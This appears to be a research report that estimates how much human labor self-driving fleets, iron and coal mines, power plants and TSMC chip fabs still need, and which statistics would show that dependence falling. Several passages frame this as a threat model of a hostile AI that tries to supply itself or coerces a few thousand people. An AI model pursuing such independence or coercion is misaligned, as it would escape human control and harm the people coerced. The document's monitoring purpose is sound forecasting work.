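In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). It served six cities at the time, and by September 1 it ran commercial services in 13 metropolitan areas. Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area, reported in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, about 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Most of the estimates are minimums because Waymo doesn't disclose exact fleet sizes.

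The best record of rides and miles since February is the California Public Utilities Commission's quarterly robotaxi data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the data to September 2026. The California rows below convert its quarterly figures to weekly averages.

| Period | Area | Vehicles | Rides per week | Driverless miles per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
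| July–September 2025 | California | – | 203,000 | about 1.3 million |
| February 2026 | all six cities | 3,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| April–June 2026 | California | – | 324,000 | 2.2 million |
| July–September 2026 | California | at least 2,100 | 310,000 | 2.5 million |

Waymo's rides in California grew by 50% between September 2025 and September 2026, a rate that would double them about every twenty months. During that year, Waymo took its cars off the freeways for more than two months, and weekly rides fell from a peak of 330,000 in April to about 288,000 in July and August. After the cars returned to the freeways, rides reached 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above the April peak.

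Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's California mileage rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%. Miles with a passenger on board increased by only about 4%, and the share of miles with no passenger rose from 41% to 48%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew ahead of demand, or that cars were driving in new areas before Waymo opened them.

Waymo's total rides across all its cities are harder to estimate after February. Cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles each gave about 24 rides a day in September. The whole fleet gave about 610,000 rides a week if cars elsewhere were as busy, or 480,000 if the average per car was the same as in February. Herger asks in a headline whether Waymo has reached four million rides a month, but that would require cars outside California to be more than twice as busy as those in it.

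### How many cars each remote worker covers

When Waymo's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent. The agent may confirm that a passenger has left the car, check whether the cabin is clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice.

Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla allows its agents to drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

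In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied in a letter that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

With 3,000 vehicles and 70 remote agents on duty, there are about 43 vehicles per agent. This overstates how much each agent covers, since many cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars are moving at once, or 23 per agent. That is about 0.04 hours of remote work per hour of driving, far below the roughly 0.3 implied by Figure AI's household trials.

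Waymo needs about 300 full-time remote workers to keep 70 seats filled around the clock. They work at only four sites, so they are already as concentrated as the support workers of a large robot fleet might be.

The ratio of vehicles to remote workers can also reflect the law. According to Human Progress, a website that tracks long-run improvements in living conditions, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly because they worried about taxi drivers losing their jobs. They have since loosened the rule, so a sudden rise in the Chinese ratio might show only that companies no longer have to employ as many operators.

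How often the cars need help is a better measure of the software, but all seven companies refused to give Senator Edward J. Markey that figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor guide to performance because its software resolves the vast majority before an agent replies. It also claimed that improvements had materially reduced requests per mile.

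According to California's data, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter. These stops account for only some of the requests for assistance, and a change in where the cars drove could have hidden progress.

Waymo's California cars each drove about 170 miles a day and stopped for help about once every 200 miles. By this rough estimate, if all the remote staff disappeared, the average car would reach a situation that now involves a person after little more than a day. It might resolve some of these situations by itself, given time, but others would leave it parked at the side of the road.

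At the same rate, Waymo's four million miles a week in February would produce about 20,000 stops a week, or fewer than two per agent per hour. Waymo says a typical exchange takes seconds, so agents may spend much of their time waiting or handling requests that do not count as stops. If they mostly wait, Waymo could double its fleet without hiring many more agents.

Remote staff can also cause errors. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

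### The people at the depots

Remote agents are a small part of Waymo's workforce. In its letter, the company listed mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the chargers, construction workers who build the depots, and service staff who prepare cars for passengers. It also employs or contracts security guards, facilities managers, and professional drivers who test the software. Cars that break down or crash also need people to tow them.

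When a taxi has no driver, somebody at a depot has to deal with the dirty seats, low batteries and flat tires that a driver would handle during a shift. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found worse things than human feces on a back seat.

Waymo says it is creating thousands of jobs in operations, but it has not published how many workers it needs to keep its cars running. At 15 miles an hour, human drivers would need about 267,000 hours to cover four million miles, which is a week's work for 6,700 people. If "thousands" meant 3,000 permanent jobs, Waymo would be saving a little more than half of that labor. The saving could be larger, because building depots and testing software are partly one-off tasks. Measuring it would require Waymo's worker-hours per 1,000 miles, including contractors' hours.

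### Aurora's trucks in Texas

Freight matters more than taxis to AI's supply chain because ore, chemicals, steel, transformers and finished servers all travel partly by truck. Aurora began running trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. The table shows its progress.

| Date | Driverless miles so far | Trucks | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | over 100,000 | 5 | Dallas–Houston, with Fort Worth–El Paso just added |
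| January–February 2026 | over 250,000 | – | 10 routes, counting each direction |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | – | – |
| Early December 2026 | – | more than 20, built or in the fleet | – |

The October figures are from Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025), and the January mileage is from Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The June total is from Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), and the December count is from *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), an article for investors.

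Some of Aurora's "driverless" trucks still carried a person. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported in October 2025 that new hardware would allow trips without a "partner-requested observer". In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora still expected to drop the observer only when it moved to a new fleet of trucks made by International. Since this depended on a different truck, the request probably came from the maker of the earlier one and had more to do with the vehicle than with Aurora's software. A trip with an observer saves no labor, because one person still travels the whole way.

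Aurora's new trucks arrived in July 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Roush, which fits them with Aurora's equipment, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

In October 2025, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, expected to have hundreds of trucks on the road by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. A year later, late parts and quality checks were slowing assembly, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reported. Aurora planned to add 20 trucks a week from early December, which would give it only about 100 by the end of the year.

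Bad weather also constrained Aurora's driverless trucking in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Aurora disclosed this in February 2026, when it released software that could handle rain, fog and heavy wind. This limit matters less for AI's self-sufficiency than for Aurora's profits, because a factory with a few weeks of spare parts can wait out a storm.

Aurora also relies on remote assistance. Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, and that they can advise a truck but not drive it. If nobody answers a request, the truck is supposed to pull over safely. Aurora did not disclose how many specialists it has, so outsiders cannot calculate its ratio of vehicles to remote workers.

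People still do most of the work at either end of a trip. Warehouse workers load and unload trailers, and terminal staff refuel and inspect the trucks. Technicians repair the trucks and calibrate their sensors, and Aurora has helped set up an apprenticeship to train more technicians. Lee expects this division of labor.

Some of a driver's duties disappear only after regulators change the rules. American truckers must set out warning triangles on the road when their trucks break down, which a driverless truck cannot do. Aurora obtained a five-year federal exemption that lets it use warning lights on the cab instead.

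Aurora's customers are not necessarily cutting staff either. Value Truck, a carrier whose freight includes heavy industrial equipment, plans to use driverless trucks between Dallas and Laredo and between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Aurora announced that Value Truck's own drivers will concentrate on local freight. If freight volumes grow quickly enough, trucking could employ as many people as before, as Lee expects of partly automated industries.

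Aurora's runs to a sand mine in Monahans, Texas, may be its most relevant project for the AI production stack, because mines are often far from the large terminals that suit driverless trucks. In February 2026 a person still rode in the truck to supervise these trips. Driverless trucks inside mines have an easier job because they stay on private roads.

### Why miles are a better measure than vehicles

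Fleet sizes and orders can overstate deployment, because vehicles may sit unused and orders may fall through. Hirschbach Motor Lines has an agreement for up to 500 Aurora trucks, while Charger Logistics has signed only a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028. Aurora's shares fell by more than 13% on the day it announced the Charger deal along with its quarterly results.

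Aurora drove about 150,000 driverless miles between late October 2025 and January 2026, or roughly 50,000 a month, and another 190,000 from January to June, or about 38,000 a month. Its monthly mileage did not grow, even though its network tripled in the meantime. If a long-haul driver covers 100,000 miles a year, Aurora's total through June is what four or five drivers would drive in a year, and what Waymo's cars drive in less than a day.

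Mileage can also mislead because it can include empty driving, as Waymo's does in California. Miles with a paying passenger or a load are a better indicator, and the best indicator would also exclude trips with an observer on board.

For years, the most quoted measure of self-driving technology was the disengagement count. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time the safety driver took over for safety reasons or the software handed back control. Journalists and investors then ranked the companies by how many miles they drove per disengagement.

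These rankings were unreliable because companies chose where to test and had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted. A company driving on quiet suburban streets could outscore one with better software in downtown San Francisco. A company could also improve its score by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

The disengagement count also becomes useless once a car has no safety driver, because nobody is on board to disengage it. This is the stage that matters most for measuring dependence on people. Waymo could report no disengagements for its driverless cars in a quarter when they stopped for remote help more than 160,000 times.

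### What self-driving history says about other machines

Lee bases much of his skepticism about robots on Waymo. In his debate with Cotra, he recalled that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. People thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but the timing proved very hard to predict. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee still expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and winning regulatory approval take time.

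Whether Waymo has reached 99.99% depends on what counts as a case. In the third quarter of 2026, at least 96% of its California rides and about 99.5% of its miles there involved no stop for remote help. To reach 99.99% of miles, stops would have to become about fifty times rarer.

Waymo does much better on safety. It reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, including minor contact, or six per million miles. By its own comparison, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. People were still helping the cars in the hardest moments. Robots in a chip factory might likewise become safe and profitable years before they could work without someone on call.

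Binder, who calculated how quickly a robot could pay for itself, instead thinks Waymo is expanding slowly because it has to map each new city and build custom software for it, which a system with human-level intelligence would not need. If he is right, the history of self-driving cars is weak evidence of what will happen once AI is more general.

Waymo's expansion in 2026 does not fit this explanation very well. The company more than doubled the number of areas it served in under seven months, without human-level AI. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about a sixth of the roughly 1,500 square miles that twelve of its service areas covered at the start of September. Aurora says its software can now build most of the map for a new route after a person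 has driven it once.

Waymo's fleet and ridership grew much more slowly than the area it covered. The fleet increased by about a fifth between February and September. In California, where Waymo had already done the mapping, weekly rides in September were only slightly above their April peak. The extra empty miles suggest that weak demand was part of the reason, and the freeway pause was another. Waymo also had to wait for California's regulator, which approved its expansion across much of the state in mid-August. Aurora had routes and customers but too few trucks.

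These delays support Lee's view that machines take years to spread after they start working. They are weaker evidence against Binder, whose argument concerns an AI that does not exist yet. Such an AI could replace the remote agents and might also help a supplier fix a faulty part, but if the fleet grew by only 20 trucks a week, that would still limit how much freight the AI could move.

If Waymo's rides kept growing by 50% a year, as they did in California, they would increase tenfold in a little under six years. If they doubled every year, as its California miles nearly did, that would take a little over three years. To reach its goal of 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030, Aurora would have to double its fleet roughly every six months for four years, starting from about 100 trucks at the end of 2026. Paxton notes that self-driving trucks had long seemed about to take off, and he sees only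 "signs of life" in 2026.

The rate at which Waymo's cars stop for remote help, measured per 1,000 miles, could help settle the dispute between Lee and Binder. If Waymo needs more general AI, a better model should cut the rate sharply in every city at once. If Lee is right about the last fraction of a percent, the rate will fall slowly and unpredictably, even as Waymo opens new cities and adds thousands of cars.

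## Workers per tonne and per megawatt: Pilbara mines, American coal and power plants

Mining companies were running driverless trucks years before Aurora put one on a Texas highway. In 2011 Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest miners, agreed with the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu to put 150 of them into its iron ore mines in Western Australia. That is long enough ago to check whether the mines now need fewer people.

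The usual way to measure dependence on human labor is to track labor input per unit of output, such as worker-hours per tonne of ore or workers per megawatt of power plant. Statisticians decide whose work counts, add up the hours, divide by the output, and repeat the calculation every year under the same rules. They often publish the inverse, tonnes per worker-hour. This measure can't replace the removal test, but it can be calculated from existing records.

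Output per employee can be misleading when mines use contractors. Suppose a mine with 1,000 employees digs 10 million tonnes a year, then transfers 300 of them to an outside firm. Output per employee jumps from 10,000 tonnes to about 14,300, even though the same 1,000 people still do the work. Australia's national statistics have this problem, according to the *Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2014* of Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum. The national statistics count truck and train drivers at mine sites under postal and warehousing, caterers under accommodation and food, and contractors who strip away the rock above the ore under site preparation. Replacing those drivers with machines might not change the national count of miners. The state's own count is better for this purpose because it uses safety reports from every operating mine, which cover contractors as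 well as employees.

An industry average can also change when the mix of products or mines changes. If an easy mine expands while a difficult one closes, the industry's output per worker rises even if neither mine adds machinery.

### Driverless trucks and trains in the Pilbara

Western Australia produced 35% of the world's iron ore in 2023, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Western Australian Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2023–24* (2025). Nearly all of it comes from the Pilbara, a hot, thinly populated region in the north. The ore is made into steel, which AI needs for data centers, turbines and transmission towers. Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue dominate the industry, and about 50,000 of its 60,844 workers were at their sites in 2014.

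Rio Tinto put its first driverless trucks into four mines. Each could carry about 290 tonnes, and the fleet had moved 150 million tonnes of material, a third of it in the latest year (iTnews, *Rio Tinto grows driverless truck fleet*). Komatsu delivered its 300th driverless truck to the company about thirteen years after their 2011 agreement (AlCircle, *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*). This made the fleet twice the size first planned. In 2018 Rio Tinto also began running loaded ore trains without drivers, on what it called the first automated heavy-haul, long-distance rail network (*World first autonomous trains deployed*). BHP and Fortescue also run driverless trucks.

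The table sets the state's iron ore output against the number of people working at its iron ore sites.

| Period | Iron ore (million tonnes) | Workers on site | Tonnes per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 740 | 55,990 | 13,200 |
| July 2023–June 2024 | 866 | 62,950 | 13,800 |
| July 2024–June 2025 | 864 | 65,496 | 13,200 |
| July 2025–June 2026 | – | 67,678 | – |

The 2015 headcount is from the state mines department's *Iron ore and gold reach record*. The 2015 tonnage is calculated from Mining Weekly's *WA mineral, petroleum sales up by $3.4bn in 2016*, which reported 3% growth to 762 million tonnes in 2016. The later rows use the 2023–24 digest, the *Statistics Digest 2024–25* (2026), the state government's summary of the 2024–25 digest and the government's *Economic indicators* page (2026).

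Output and the workforce each grew by about 17% between 2015 and 2024–25, so output per worker did not change. The most recent headcount is a record. Unless output also rose by more than 3% in 2025–26, output per worker fell that year.

The comparison slightly understates the growth in output per worker, because the 2015 figure counts people while the later ones count full-time equivalents of 2,000 hours on site. Miners often work longer than that. American coal statistics imply about 2,200 hours a year per miner. If Pilbara workers did the same in 2015, output per full-time equivalent has risen by about 11% since then, or roughly 1% a year, during the period when driverless trucks and trains became routine.

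Driverless trucks have little visible effect on workers per tonne because most people at an iron ore site don't drive trucks. Driving one truck every hour of the year takes 8,760 hours, the work of about 4.4 full-time drivers. Rio Tinto's 300 driverless trucks could therefore replace at most about 1,300 drivers, or 2% of the state's iron ore workforce. If BHP and Fortescue each had as many, the total would be about 4,000 drivers, or 6%.

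The 2014 digest lists some of their workplaces. The three companies' main ports had more than 8,000 workers, and BHP's Yarnima power station had 418. The digest has separate entries for fuel depots, railway sites and the villages where workers sleep. Between 2013 and 2014, staff numbers fell at two of the four mines with the first driverless trucks, from 1,588 to 1,503 at West Angelas and from 1,233 to 1,069 at Yandicoogina. They rose at the other two, from 718 to 967 at Hope Downs 4 and from 387 to 824 at Nammuldi. The trucks did not necessarily cause any of these changes.

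Building new mines also takes labor. The state government attributes the latest growth in iron ore and gold jobs to new projects and expansions. Several of the iron ore projects under construction are "sustaining" projects, which replace output from depleting deposits. A mining company therefore needs builders even if it never expands, and so would an AI that wanted steel for more than a few decades.

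Some mine jobs have moved to Perth, the state capital, more than 1,000 kilometers away. Rio Tinto's operations center there runs driverless drills, according to Mining Technology, and coordinates them with the trucks and trains. One person in Perth can look after several machines, so the move saves labor. But the state's method of counting workers leaves out staff in administrative offices away from the mines, and it does not mention control rooms. If Perth staff are missing from the count, every job that moves there looks like a job lost to automation.

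People are also needed when something breaks. Mechanics still service the driverless trucks, although Sam Walsh, then Rio Tinto's chief executive, said the trucks had cut maintenance costs, fuel use and tire wear. In the year to June 2024 a train collision and bad weather at the ports reduced Rio Tinto's output, and Fortescue had a derailment. Clearing a wrecked train from a desert railway is the sort of rare, awkward job that Lee expects people to keep.

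These figures also add to Cotra's map of the AI production stack. If every country mined iron ore with as few workers per tonne as Western Australia did in 2023–24, world output would take about 180,000 workers. The real number must be higher, since few places have such rich deposits or large machines. Only part of the ore is for AI, but mining this one material would still take far more people than the few thousand Cotra thinks a hostile AI might manage to coerce.

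### American coal since 1949

U.S. coal mines produced 0.72 short tons (about 0.65 tonnes) per employee-hour in 1949, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Mining Productivity, 1949-2022*. By 2021 the figure was 6.71, more than nine times as high. It then fell for three years in a row, to 5.22 in 2024, according to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Mining Productivity Trends* (2025), which republishes the government's data. A separate index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, available in FRED's *Labor Productivity for Mining* (2026), shows almost the same drop of 22%.

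Productivity at American coal mines changes for reasons other than how much machinery they use, and the first is the split between surface and underground mining. At a surface mine, crews strip off the rock and dig the coal from above with very large equipment. Underground, they have to hold up the roof, pump in air and work in narrow spaces. The table combines the productivity figures with tonnages from the association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends* (2025).

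| Year | Underground, tons per hour | Surface, tons per hour | All mines, tons per hour | Share of coal from surface mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.89 | 9.46 | 5.55 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4.03 | 11.38 | 6.71 | 62% |
| 2024 | 3.24 | 8.94 | 5.22 | 60% |

Between 2010 and 2024, productivity rose by 12% in underground mines and fell by 5% in surface mines, while the average for all mines fell by 6%. The average fell because a larger share of coal came from underground. If surface coal's share had stayed at 69%, the average would have risen by 4%, to about 5.78. A shift toward surface mining would raise the average and make the industry look more automated than it is.

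The split explains little of the fall in productivity since 2021, because productivity dropped by about a fifth in both kinds of mine. The mines employed 11% more miners in 2024 than in 2021 and produced 11% less coal. A likely reason is that companies rehired after the pandemic and then kept most of their crews as sales weakened, since a mine needs ventilation, maintenance and safety staff however much coal it sells.

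Output per worker depends on geology as well as machinery. In 2023, surface mines in Montana produced 16.07 tons of coal per employee-hour and those in Alabama produced 1.42, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Surface Coal Mining Productivity By State and Mining Method, 2023*. Mines in both states could buy the same excavators, so the difference comes largely from how thick the coal seams are and how much rock covers them.

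The most mechanized underground method is longwall mining, in which a machine shears coal from a face hundreds of meters long while hydraulic supports hold up the roof and advance behind it. The main alternative, continuous mining, uses a smaller cutting machine that tunnels through the seam and leaves pillars of coal standing. In West Virginia in 2024, longwalls produced 3.91 tons per hour, about twice the 1.91 tons from continuous mining (*Underground Coal Mining Productivity by State and Mining Method, 2024*). But continuous mining in Illinois produced 6.93 tons per hour, well above West Virginia's longwalls, and in Alabama the two methods were almost equal.

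Mine size also affects output per hour. Illinois mines that produced more than a million tons in 2023 averaged 7.94 tons per hour, while those that produced 10,000 tons or less averaged 1.37, according to another of the agency's tables. When a small mine closes, the average rises even without any automation.

Anyone using such a series as a warning should therefore compare mines of similar size that use the same method in the same state. A jump in longwall output per hour in one state would be much better evidence of automation than a jump in the national average.

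Despite these complications, the long rise in productivity since 1949 is real. The coal that American mines produced in 2024 would have taken about 710 million hours of work at 1949 productivity, but it took about 98 million. Machines and the move to easier coal had removed six out of every seven hours, though the mines still could not run without the remaining labor.

Federal agencies differ on how many people worked those hours. The National Mining Association's *Most Requested Coal Statistics 2024* (2025) gives two totals for that year, 44,060 from the Energy Information Administration and 66,818 from the Mine Safety and Health Administration. The smaller total covers miners who work for mine operators, so much of the gap is probably contractors. Using it makes each miner look about 50% more productive. The ratio between the two totals hardly changed from 2017 to 2024, so there is no sign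 that operators were hiding their workforce by outsourcing it.

### The people who run power plants

Power plant staffing is usually measured in people per megawatt of capacity, and nuclear plants need the most. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* reported a consultancy's finding that American plants with two reactors employed 0.58 people per megawatt, counting long-term contractors and head-office support. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector* gives almost the same figure, about 600 people for a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

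The best official source for wind and solar jobs is payroll data from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published a study of power plant jobs in June 2026. The study gives job numbers but not capacity, so the table below divides jobs by round figures of 95,000 megawatts for nuclear and 150,000 each for wind and solar. The last column adjusts for average output, assuming that nuclear plants run at 90% of their capacity, wind farms at 33% and solar farms at 25%.

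| Plants | Private-sector jobs, December 2025 | Jobs per megawatt of capacity | Jobs per megawatt actually generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 37,202 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wind | 15,049 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Solar | 16,928 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Solar farms employ far fewer workers than nuclear plants per megawatt of capacity, but about as many per unit of electricity generated. The solar figure may be too high, since companies that own solar farms also employ people to develop new ones. The nuclear figure is too low because it leaves out contractors and government-owned plants, which is probably why it is well below the consultancy's 0.58.

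Gas plants are missing from the table because the bureau groups them with coal and oil, which makes the fossil-fuel series a bad guide to automation. Jobs at fossil-fuel plants fell by a quarter, from 98,700 in January 2014 to 73,900 in December 2024, though the total has stayed at around 75,000 since 2021. Between 2014 and 2024 the number of coal plants owned by electric utilities fell by 49%, and gas plants, which have become more efficient, replaced many of them. The average worker's job may have changed little even as the mix of plants changed.

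Nuclear staffing has changed greatly for reasons unrelated to automation. The blogger Jack Devanney quotes figures from the consultancy Navigant in *Manning Madness*, his polemic against overstaffing. The median American nuclear plant had 241 staff in the late 1970s, 426 in the early 1980s and 913 in the early 1990s. Navigant attributed the growth to new rules and the industry's own requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though some of it may reflect larger plants. Devanney thinks much of the added work is useless.

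Whether or not he is right, the history matters for estimating how many people AI would need. Today's headcount includes people who do paperwork, audits and safety checks, which a hostile AI might not care about. The 1970s figure of 241 people is a more sobering estimate of how few could keep a plant going for a while. Staff numbers could also fall by half without any new machine if regulators relaxed the rules, and an observer might mistake the change for automation.

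American nuclear jobs fell from about 52,100 at the end of 2012 to 37,200 at the end of 2025. Twelve reactors shut in the decade from 2013, and at 600 workers each they would account for about 7,200 of the 14,900 lost jobs. The rest may be due to leaner staffing, outsourcing or plants being moved to a different category in the statistics. Reclassification has changed the bureau's count of nuclear workers before. The count rose by more than 6,000 between December 2002 and January 2003, which is more reactor staff than the industry could hire and train in a month.

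### Building plants and repairing the grid

Power plants need workers to build and dismantle them as well as to run them. The Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 1,200 workers for ten years to build it, 600 for fifty years to run it, and about 500 for up to ten years to dismantle it. An AI could keep its present computers on without the builders until the plants wore out, but it would need them to power more computers.

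In 2024, 49% of Americans employed in solar power worked in construction and only 4% worked for utilities, according to Department of Energy figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cites. Robots that install solar panels would replace construction labor, so even if they succeeded completely, they would barely reduce employment at the plants themselves. Their progress has to be measured in construction hours per megawatt installed, including the hours people spend unloading panels, connecting wiring and recovering robots that get stuck.

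Published "jobs per megawatt" figures often mix all these groups. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a U.S. government research center, lists several forecasts of energy jobs that combine manufacturing, construction and operation. In another of the laboratory's reports, coal power creates 6.9 jobs and biomass 11.5 for each megawatt produced over a year. Those totals describe a plant's whole effect on the economy, so using them as staffing levels would overstate the number of people needed on site many times over.

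The power plant series also leaves out grid workers, because the bureau counts generation separately from the companies that carry electricity to customers. A robot that works on live lines could save line crews many hours without changing any figure above. To judge such a robot, an outsider would need the crew hours per repair before and after its introduction, and the share of repairs it can finish, since fixing a line that is down in a forest after a storm is much harder than a planned replacement in good weather.

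### How soon a sudden fall would show

If AI began replacing these workers quickly, the change would probably show up first, among official sources, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers. The survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and gives separate totals for fossil and non-fossil power plants. Its figures are noisy. Non-fossil jobs fell by 2,000, or more than 2%, between July and August 2025 and had recovered by the end of the year. But a fall of 10% over three months would stand out. The bureau's fuller count, which separates nuclear, wind and solar, comes later.

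Western Australia's data is slower to show changes in labor. Mines reported their hours every month until 2022 and now do so every quarter, but the state publishes twelve-month totals, which smooth out sudden changes. If half the iron ore workforce left on April 1, the total for the year to June would fall by only about 12%. Publishing each quarter's hours separately would fix this at almost no cost, since the state already collects them.

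The coal figures are published with the longest delay. The mining association's charts showed 2024 data in late 2025, and the labor productivity index still ended at 2024 in June 2026. A fast transition could be well advanced before either series showed it.

A fall in jobs also has to be checked against output. Employment at Western Australia's nickel mines dropped from 10,434 in 2023–24 to 4,698 a year later because prices had slumped and companies had shut the mines, not because of automation. The alarming sign would be steady output with a collapsing workforce, counting contractors and remote staff.

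Hiring plans could give earlier notice than any of these counts, because an industry that expected machines to take over would cut training places before it cut existing jobs. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the United States needs to recruit and train about 4,000 nuclear workers a year, or 108,000 by 2050, to keep its existing plants staffed. This is evidence that, as of 2024, the nuclear industry did not expect machines to take over.

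The most useful mining data may be the employment figures for each site, which Western Australia's government publishes alongside its state totals. Rio Tinto designed its newer Gudai-Darri mine with more automation than its older ones, including a driverless water truck that the company announced in 2021 as the first of its kind, according to Business Wire's *Rio Tinto Teams Up with Caterpillar for Zero Emissions Autonomous Trucks*. The site figures and the company's tonnages could be used to compare workers per tonne at Gudai-Darri with West Angelas or Yandicoogina every year. If the newest mines needed half as many people per tonne as the older ones, the state average would take a decade or more to reflect it, because old mines close slowly.

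## Workers per wafer: TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It shipped about 221 wafers per employee in 2018 and about 166 in 2025. Its fabs are among the most automated factories in the world, yet it had about a third more employees per wafer shipped in 2025 than in 2018.

TSMC counts wafer shipments in 12-inch equivalents because some of its fabs use smaller wafers. An 8-inch wafer has four ninths the area of a 12-inch one, so it counts as 0.44. Shipments grew from 8.8 million 12-inch equivalents in 2015 to 10.8 million in 2018, according to TSMC's *Form 20-F*, its yearly filing with the American stock market regulator. They reached 15.0 million in 2025, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

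The table divides shipments by the year-end headcount in TSMC's annual reports. Technicians are the production line staff, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

| Year | Wafers (millions) | Employees | Technicians | Wafers per employee | Wafers per technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10.75 | 48,752 | 17,064 | 221 | 630 |
| 2019 | 10.07 | 51,297 | 17,160 | 196 | 587 |
| 2024 | 12.91 | 83,825 | 24,404 | 154 | 529 |
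| 2025 | 15.02 | 90,557 | 24,917 | 166 | 603 |

### Why each wafer takes more people

Between 2018 and 2025, wafer shipments grew by 40% and TSMC's workforce by 86%. If staff had grown only as fast as shipments, TSMC would have had about 68,100 employees in 2025, 22,400 fewer than it did. Only about 1,100 of the extra 22,400 are technicians. Most are professionals, whose number doubled from 22,285 in TSMC's 2018 report to 44,690, and the rest are managers and assistants.

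Some of the professionals do research. TSMC spent 21% more on research and development in 2025 than in 2024, and was developing several future generations of chips at once. But the professionals probably also include many engineers who keep the production machines working, so a running fab needs engineers as well as technicians.

TSMC also does more work on each wafer. A fab builds up a chip in layers, repeatedly coating the wafer, projecting a pattern onto it, etching the pattern and cleaning off the residue. The newest chips need many more of these steps than older ones. If the average wafer in 2025 needed a third more steps than in 2018, the number of steps per employee would not have changed.

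TSMC's newer work in advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, adds employees without adding wafers, because the wafers involved have already been counted. This work has grown strongly since 2023 because of demand for AI chips.

New fabs have a similar effect, because a company has to hire and train workers before production starts. TSMC's second fab in Arizona is due to reach high-volume production in the second half of 2027. The company was also building a third fab there, a second in Japan and one in Germany.

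Weak demand can distort the figures too, as it did in American coal mining. In 2023 TSMC's orders fell as customers used up chips they had stockpiled, but its workforce still grew by about 3,400. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* gives its 2024 capacity as about 17 million wafers, and its fabs ran at only about three quarters of that. When orders recovered in 2025, shipments rose by 16% with only 2% more technicians. Comparing 2024 and 2025 alone could make the recovery look like a leap in automation.

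Spare capacity does not explain the longer decline, because capacity per employee also fell by about a quarter. In 2018 TSMC's fabs ran at 87% of capacity, which implies a capacity of about 12.4 million wafers, or 254 per employee. In 2025 their capacity was a little over 17 million wafers, or about 190 per employee.

TSMC expects to ship 16 to 17 million wafers in 2026. If its workforce grows by 8% again, that will be 164 to 174 wafers per employee. A much higher figure would be worth investigating, although a hiring pause could also cause one.

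### Wafers, transistors or revenue

The trend reverses if output is measured in revenue. TSMC's revenue per employee doubled from NT$21 million in 2018 to NT$42 million (about $1.35 million) in 2025. Its revenue per wafer rose from about NT$96,000 to NT$254,000, partly because newer chips sell for more. *Chip manufacturing*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, also attributes TSMC's growth partly to rising chip prices. Higher prices don't change how many workers a fab needs, so revenue is a poor guide to dependence on labor.

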